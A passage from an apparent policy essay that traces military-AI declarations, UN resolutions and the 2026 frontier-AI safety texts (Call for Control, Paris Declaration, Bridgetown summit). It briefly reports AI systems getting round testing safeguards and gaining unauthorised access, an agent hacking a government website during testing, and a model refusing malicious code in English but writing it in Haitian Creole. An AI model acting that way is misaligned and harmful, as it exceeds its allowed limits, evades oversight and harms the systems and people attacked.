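The State Department unveiled its declaration in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea. On the same day, 57 governments at the summit, including the United States and China, agreed a joint call to action. It had no legal force, and it promised further dialogue and invited states to write national policies. China recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

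The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed Blueprint for Action, which brought back the American nuclear clause in nearly the same words. About sixty countries endorsed the Blueprint, as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported, but China did not. Just Security gives the nuclear language as the main reason. When Presidents Biden and Xi met that November, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may therefore have objected less to the principle than to accepting it at the summit. The Blueprint's wording was also broader, covering the actions leading up to a decision as well as the decision itself.

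The outcome document of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, dropped the clause and did not mention nuclear weapons at all (REAIM, 2026). China still did not endorse it, so the clause can't have been the only obstacle. The United States did not endorse it either. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, counted 35 endorsements, down from about sixty for each earlier document. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign anything, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45 states, including Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons.

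| Subject | US text, February 2023 | US text, November 2023 | REAIM text, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | International humanitarian law | All applicable international law, humanitarian law in particular | The same, with human rights law named |
| Records | Auditable by defence staff | "transparent to and auditable by" defence staff | Audit trails and incident reports |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control | Absent | Absent |
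| Endorsements | None in public for eight months | 32 states, later more than 50 | 35 states, later 45 |

Several of the American measures have close equivalents in the REAIM text of 2026, including legal reviews, testing for defined uses, and training so that operators understand what a system can and can't do. Good military practice would lead many governments to the same list, and NATO's principles are another possible source. Still, 45 states had now adopted the approach the Pentagon had promoted as their working programme, while the US government had lost interest in it. The REAIM text adds arrangements for crisis communication and a warning that general or even superhuman AI could outpace testing methods. It leaves out the American request that forces be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

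The REAIM governments had meanwhile introduced two resolutions on military AI in the General Assembly. The United States supported the first, in 2024, but opposed the second, in 2025. The Trump administration argued that the second risked a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American forces. It also considered UN decisions on the future of AI a violation of national sovereignty. The Assembly adopted the second resolution anyway, but it required only a three-day informal meeting, planned for Geneva in June 2026, so American opposition had not yet been seriously tested.

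### Timing, power or forum

The Hague event comes close to an experiment because two texts on military AI appeared there. The call that governments had agreed jointly had 57 supporters at once, while the text that the United States had written alone had none for eight months, even though the United States was the strongest military power present. Being early did not help the American text until other states contributed to it. The comparison is imperfect because the joint call was less demanding and did not mention nuclear control.

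Within a forum, however, moving first had some value. The United States put a resolution before the General Assembly three months before China did, and China's resolution copied forty consecutive words from it. As in the standards game, the second mover gained more by accepting the existing language than by contesting it. The words China accepted were fairly harmless, and it still got a resolution on its own subject.

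Power explains who signed and how long the work went on better than it explains what the texts said. American diplomacy nearly doubled the number of states backing the military declaration within five months, and the process stopped when Washington stopped supporting it. China could offer training places and a headquarters in Shanghai, which few other governments could have paid for. But China could not get "equal rights" through the General Assembly, and the United States had to drop the nuclear clause from its own declaration. Strange's argument that agreements follow the interests of the strong explains the end of the American process much better than it explains those two concessions.

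The choice of forum best explains what happened to the wording. China had well over 140 supporters at the UN, but it needed the consent of the whole membership and lost "equal rights" and human control. It kept both in the text it wrote itself, which no other country had to agree to. The United States faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale, gaining more than fifty endorsements for its declaration by dropping the nuclear clause. About sixty countries then accepted nearly the same clause at the REAIM summit in Seoul. By this standard, Britain did unusually well at Bletchley, where it controlled the draft and its definition imposed no obligations.

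A country's choice of forum is hard to separate completely from its power. China took its Initiative to the General Assembly because developing countries are a majority there, and founded WAICO because it had the resources to. A small state that dislikes the available forums usually can't create another one.

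## Did the first framing or new events bring frontier risk back in 2026?

In February 2026, 87 states endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "risk". By November, national leaders and AI companies were signing one in Paris that was mostly about the risks of frontier models. New events best explain when the subject came back, since the texts and institutions of 2023 and 2024 had been just as available in February, but those texts explain more of what governments then wrote than the new events do.

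### From Evian to Bridgetown

The main meetings took place within about five months. Two of the texts stayed open for signature, so the number of supporters depends on when they are counted.

| Date in 2026 | Meeting or text | Supporters | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | G7 statement from Evian, with one paragraph on frontier AI | All G7 leaders; Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | China, which is outside the G7 |
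| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 states and the European Commission; 32 states and the Commission by 20 November | On 22 September: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
| 23 September | UN Security Council meeting on AI | The Paris signatories later cited the meeting, not a text | |
| 29 September | White House accord | President Trump and leaders of six American companies | Every other government |
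| 9 November | 2026 Paris Declaration | 9 states and 9 companies on 10 November; 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November | On 10 November: the United States, China, India, Germany; Google, Meta, xAI |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | A call to action, with no negotiated text | |

Frontier AI was a minor subject in the written statements from the G7 summit at Evian, France. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously, none of them about frontier AI. One was about protecting children online, and the G7 Research Group quotes a passage in which the leaders recognised that chatbots can undermine young people's well-being. A present harm therefore got more space than frontier risk. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked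 finance ministers to discuss AI "in light of the rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information.

The fuller discussion took place over lunch on the last day. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that this was the first time the heads of AI companies had attended a working session with G7 leaders. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes the companies as "quasi-diplomatic players" at the summit.

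Five days before the lunch, the American government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic had to suspend them for everyone, Chan reported for the Associated Press in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). This made access a pressing subject at Evian. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) describes talks on a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models. Macron said afterwards that democracies should set common standards for frontier models and keep the models away from authoritarian regimes, and he promised another meeting in September.

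### Two new first movers

Finland and Norway acted next. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins with recent events in which AI systems had been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Its signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold.

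Neither Finland nor Norway is among the 28 countries named in the Bletchley Declaration, though Finland belongs to the European Union, which endorsed it. Ten of the first 20 states to sign the Call are missing from the Bletchley list too. One of those ten, Kazakhstan, had also joined China's new AI organisation in Shanghai.

With the Call, Finland and Norway did much what Britain had done in 2023, circulating a short text ahead of larger meetings. The Call was not strictly a national first move, because international texts on frontier AI already existed and 20 states had signed it by the time it appeared. Britain could choose its guests and hold a summit around its draft, while Finland and Norway had no summit to offer and left their text open to any leader who wanted to sign.

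Several larger countries had their own plans. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that Britain had not signed the Call, even though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Canada signed on 21 September. The next day its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

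A week later the United States chose a domestic, voluntary approach. Trump signed an accord with senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

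The White House had also relied on company promises in July 2023, but in those the companies named dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication. The steps Rugaber and colleagues describe concern how a company checks itself. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without asking whether those rules cover the right dangers.

### What the Paris signatories took from earlier texts

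The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and the signatories on 10 November. Governments and companies signed the same document, which has separate promises for "policy makers" and "developers of frontier models". At Bletchley and Seoul, by contrast, states signed declarations and companies made a separate pledge. Four research and policy organisations also signed in Paris, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). One was LawZero, represented by Yoshua Bengio.

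The signatories credit five earlier efforts with laying the groundwork: the Hiroshima process, the companies' commitments at Seoul, the Evian meeting, the Security Council meeting and the Call. They don't mention Bletchley or the summits that France and India had hosted since, and they gave no reason. The reason may be that companies were signing too, and companies had put the Hiroshima code and the Seoul pledge into practice, whereas only states had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Whatever the reason, the omission is poor evidence of where the ideas came from.

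| Idea in the 2026 Paris Declaration | Earlier version | What was new in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "dangerous misuse", especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | White House commitments, Hiroshima code and Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Very little |
| "loss of control" through autonomy or misalignment | Bletchley Declaration; Seoul ministers' statement | Plainer wording than Bletchley's "unintended issues of control" |
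| Shared methods of evaluation | Bletchley and Seoul | Results in a standard format and a public repository |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limits and risks | White House commitments and Hiroshima code | Very little |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Seoul pledge to hold back dangerous models; OECD Principles as revised in 2024 | Cover models still in training or in internal use |
| Incident alerts | Incident reports in the Hiroshima code | Rapid alerts, including between governments |
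| Liability | A request from one roundtable at Bletchley | Governments recognise that law should settle who answers for large-scale damage |
| Whistleblower channels | None in the Bletchley, Hiroshima or Seoul texts | Confidential channels, without retaliation |

The older ideas are about which dangers matter and how to test for them, while most of the newer ones are about what to do when something goes wrong. Suppose a company is testing an agent that starts breaking into outside websites. Under the Seoul pledge, the company would have to decide whether the model was safe enough to develop further or release. Under the 2026 Paris Declaration, it also promises to have a way to stop the agent during the test, and governments are meant to hear about serious cases quickly.

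Some of the additions had precedents in national law. California's SB 53 already protected whistleblowers at frontier developers and required companies to report serious incidents. The signatories may have drawn on such laws, on the incidents themselves, or on both.

Frontier risk was the main subject again. "Risk" occurs 12 times in about 870 words, nearly as often, relative to length, as in the Bletchley Declaration. "Frontier" occurs six times and again refers to models that could cause severe harm. But the signatories did not define the term, so the British definition of 2023 was missing. They also left out the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul.

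The 2026 Paris Declaration also omits bias, privacy, disinformation and job losses. The Bletchley Declaration covered the first three at least briefly. The Paris text is therefore closer in scope to the agenda British officials set for the Bletchley summit, which was misuse and loss of control, than to the declaration the summit produced.

### What happened to the Call's demands

The Call's firmest demands became weaker in Paris. Mandatory testing before release became a promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the new international institution became a plan to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The signatories did commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but this requires nothing in countries without such standards.

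The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States taking part. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese press report, summarises the French chair's statement. The statement favours existing bodies such as the safety institutes' network and the Hiroshima reporting framework, which had grown from 19 participating organisations to 31. It mentions a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work only as an option.

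The same chair's statement is the likely source of a whole sentence in the 2026 Paris Declaration. In the statement, France recognised that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, so their opportunities and risks are inherently global. The declaration makes the same points in the same order. In October only the French presidency had put forward this view, and twenty days later nine governments had signed it. British wording reached Bletchley by much the same route.

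At least one word of the text was still changing at the end. Canada's copy, dated 9 November, lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results. The Dutch copy, published the next day, adds "verification", one of the tasks that the institution proposed in the Call was meant to make possible. The Dutch list of signatories also adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list.

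### Did events do the work?

If the earlier texts and institutions brought frontier risk back, one would expect the countries that had invested most in them to lead, and the subject to have survived changes of host or returned gradually as officials and experts pressed for it. If events brought it back, several governments should have taken it up soon afterward, including some that had dropped it or never worked on it, and their new promises should fit what had gone wrong.

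The timing supports the view that new events brought frontier risk back. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. Two months after the restriction, the G7 leaders at Evian referred to rapidly advancing capabilities and turned to their cyber experts. The Call followed in September, after the incidents that its signatories described.

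It is harder to tie the Call to any single incident. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in the week before 30 September that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing. The disclosure came at about the same time as the Call or just after it, so Finland and Norway probably had earlier cases in mind. The disclosure could have influenced the White House accord, which Euronews links to public pressure and reports of AI systems escaping their limits.

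When Macron hosted the 2025 Paris summit, his government gave frontier risk almost no space, but the meeting he hosted in November 2026 was almost entirely about it. The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul pledge, the testing institutes and the first full scientific report existed both times, so they cannot explain the difference on their own.

The G7 digital ministers' texts also changed within five months. In May, the G7 (2026) ministers mentioned design flaws, security weaknesses, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not loss of control. In October, the chair's statement named unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. France was in the chair both times and the members were the same, but the ministers issued the May text jointly, while France issued the October statement alone as chair. France may simply have been free to name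 a danger that the American government would not have endorsed.

The choice of leaders is also more consistent with new events as the cause. Two countries from outside the Bletchley list started the September round, while Britain, which had achieved the most in 2023, did not sign the Call at its launch and was not on the first published list of signatories in Paris. Even the Trump administration, which had taken "safety" out of its institute's name, returned to the subject. Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, though Trump played down the agreement, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" Together with the Call and the 2026 Paris Declaration, the agreement made three plans for sharing warnings in about seven weeks.

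### What events don't explain

Events alone would not have produced these texts. The incidents in the Call involved hacking and systems getting round tests, not weapons. Yet the signatories in Paris named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers alongside cyberattacks, just as the G7 had in its 2023 code. It is hard to see how the hacking incidents would have led them to that combination, but it makes sense if they inherited it from earlier texts. This evidence is not conclusive, because newer models may also have become more useful for designing biological weapons, which would have given governments a new reason to mention that danger.

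The earlier institutions also made it easier to act quickly. Only seven weeks passed between the Call and the Paris meeting. The Paris signatories could refer to the existing network of institutes instead of planning a new testing body. Bengio had led the scientific report commissioned after Bletchley, and his organisation signed the declaration. Five of the ten companies on the Canadian list had made the Seoul pledge in 2024, though one, Mistral AI, had not kept it by December 2025.

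Governments can also interpret the same event differently. When Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June, other governments mainly saw a danger in depending on American technology. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told reporters that it showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to Chan. Governments could have treated the later incidents as ordinary computer crime and left them to the police. But they already had the category of loss of control, and offices whose staff tested for it. This probably affected how they understood the incidents, though no published draft or official's account confirms it.

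A third explanation, national interest, may account for some of the support in Paris. Countries that depend on foreign models have good reason to want common standards and early warnings, whatever they think of the most extreme risks. All but one of the nine AI companies that Chan lists as guests at Evian signed in Paris. The exception was Google DeepMind, and most of the eight signatories are from outside the United States. Macron argued by video at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market. If the European Union imposed that requirement, the size of its market would matter far more than who had written the principles first.

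The June plan also weakens any explanation based only on the incidents of the following months. Macron announced his platform for common standards at Evian, so the idea behind the Paris meeting came before the Call. But in June he spoke about misuse, with frontier models falling into the wrong hands. Loss of control first appeared in the French texts in the autumn, after the incidents. Most likely, the jump in hacking ability and the dispute over access put frontier models on the leaders' agenda, and the later incidents widened the subject from misuse to loss of control.

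### Safety for countries that buy AI

Barbados and the United Nations hosted the last meeting in the sequence, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported beforehand that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers excluded military AI and planned no negotiated outcome. One roundtable was to cover access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

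At Seoul, ministers had put severe risks and help for poorer countries into separate sections of one statement. In Bridgetown, the organisers argued that such help is part of safety. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. The rapid alerts planned in Paris would be of limited use to a government that has no such team to receive them.

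Language is a similar case. The UN's scientific panel reported the day before the summit that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A model might refuse to write malicious code when asked in English but agree when asked in Haitian Creole. Companies had promised in New Delhi to test in more languages, mainly so that AI would work for more people. In that case, the testing would also reduce a frontier risk.

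Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to start work on a shared framework for managing AI risks, including common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own systems, not a treaty or regulation. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. The summit's call to action included a request for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

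Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted more power for the countries that buy AI. She agreed that a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. In the 2026 Paris Declaration, by contrast, developers would operate the shutdown mechanisms themselves. Small states had reason to care who controlled such a switch after the June suspension, when the American government in effect switched off two models for the whole world.

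Bridgetown therefore brought frontier risk closer to the demands for capacity that China, India and many developing countries had been making. The Call had already moved in this direction by asking that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Bridgetown did not clearly bring frontier risk closer to most present harms. Guterres spoke about inequality between countries and the power of a few companies, but the framework he outlined is for the safety of AI models. It does not appear to cover workers dismissed by algorithms or tenants rejected by screening software, who were central to the complaints in 2023.

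Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned against the combination in 2025. No one had to sign it, so it is too early to say how many governments accept it. The framework will also need someone to organise the work, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.
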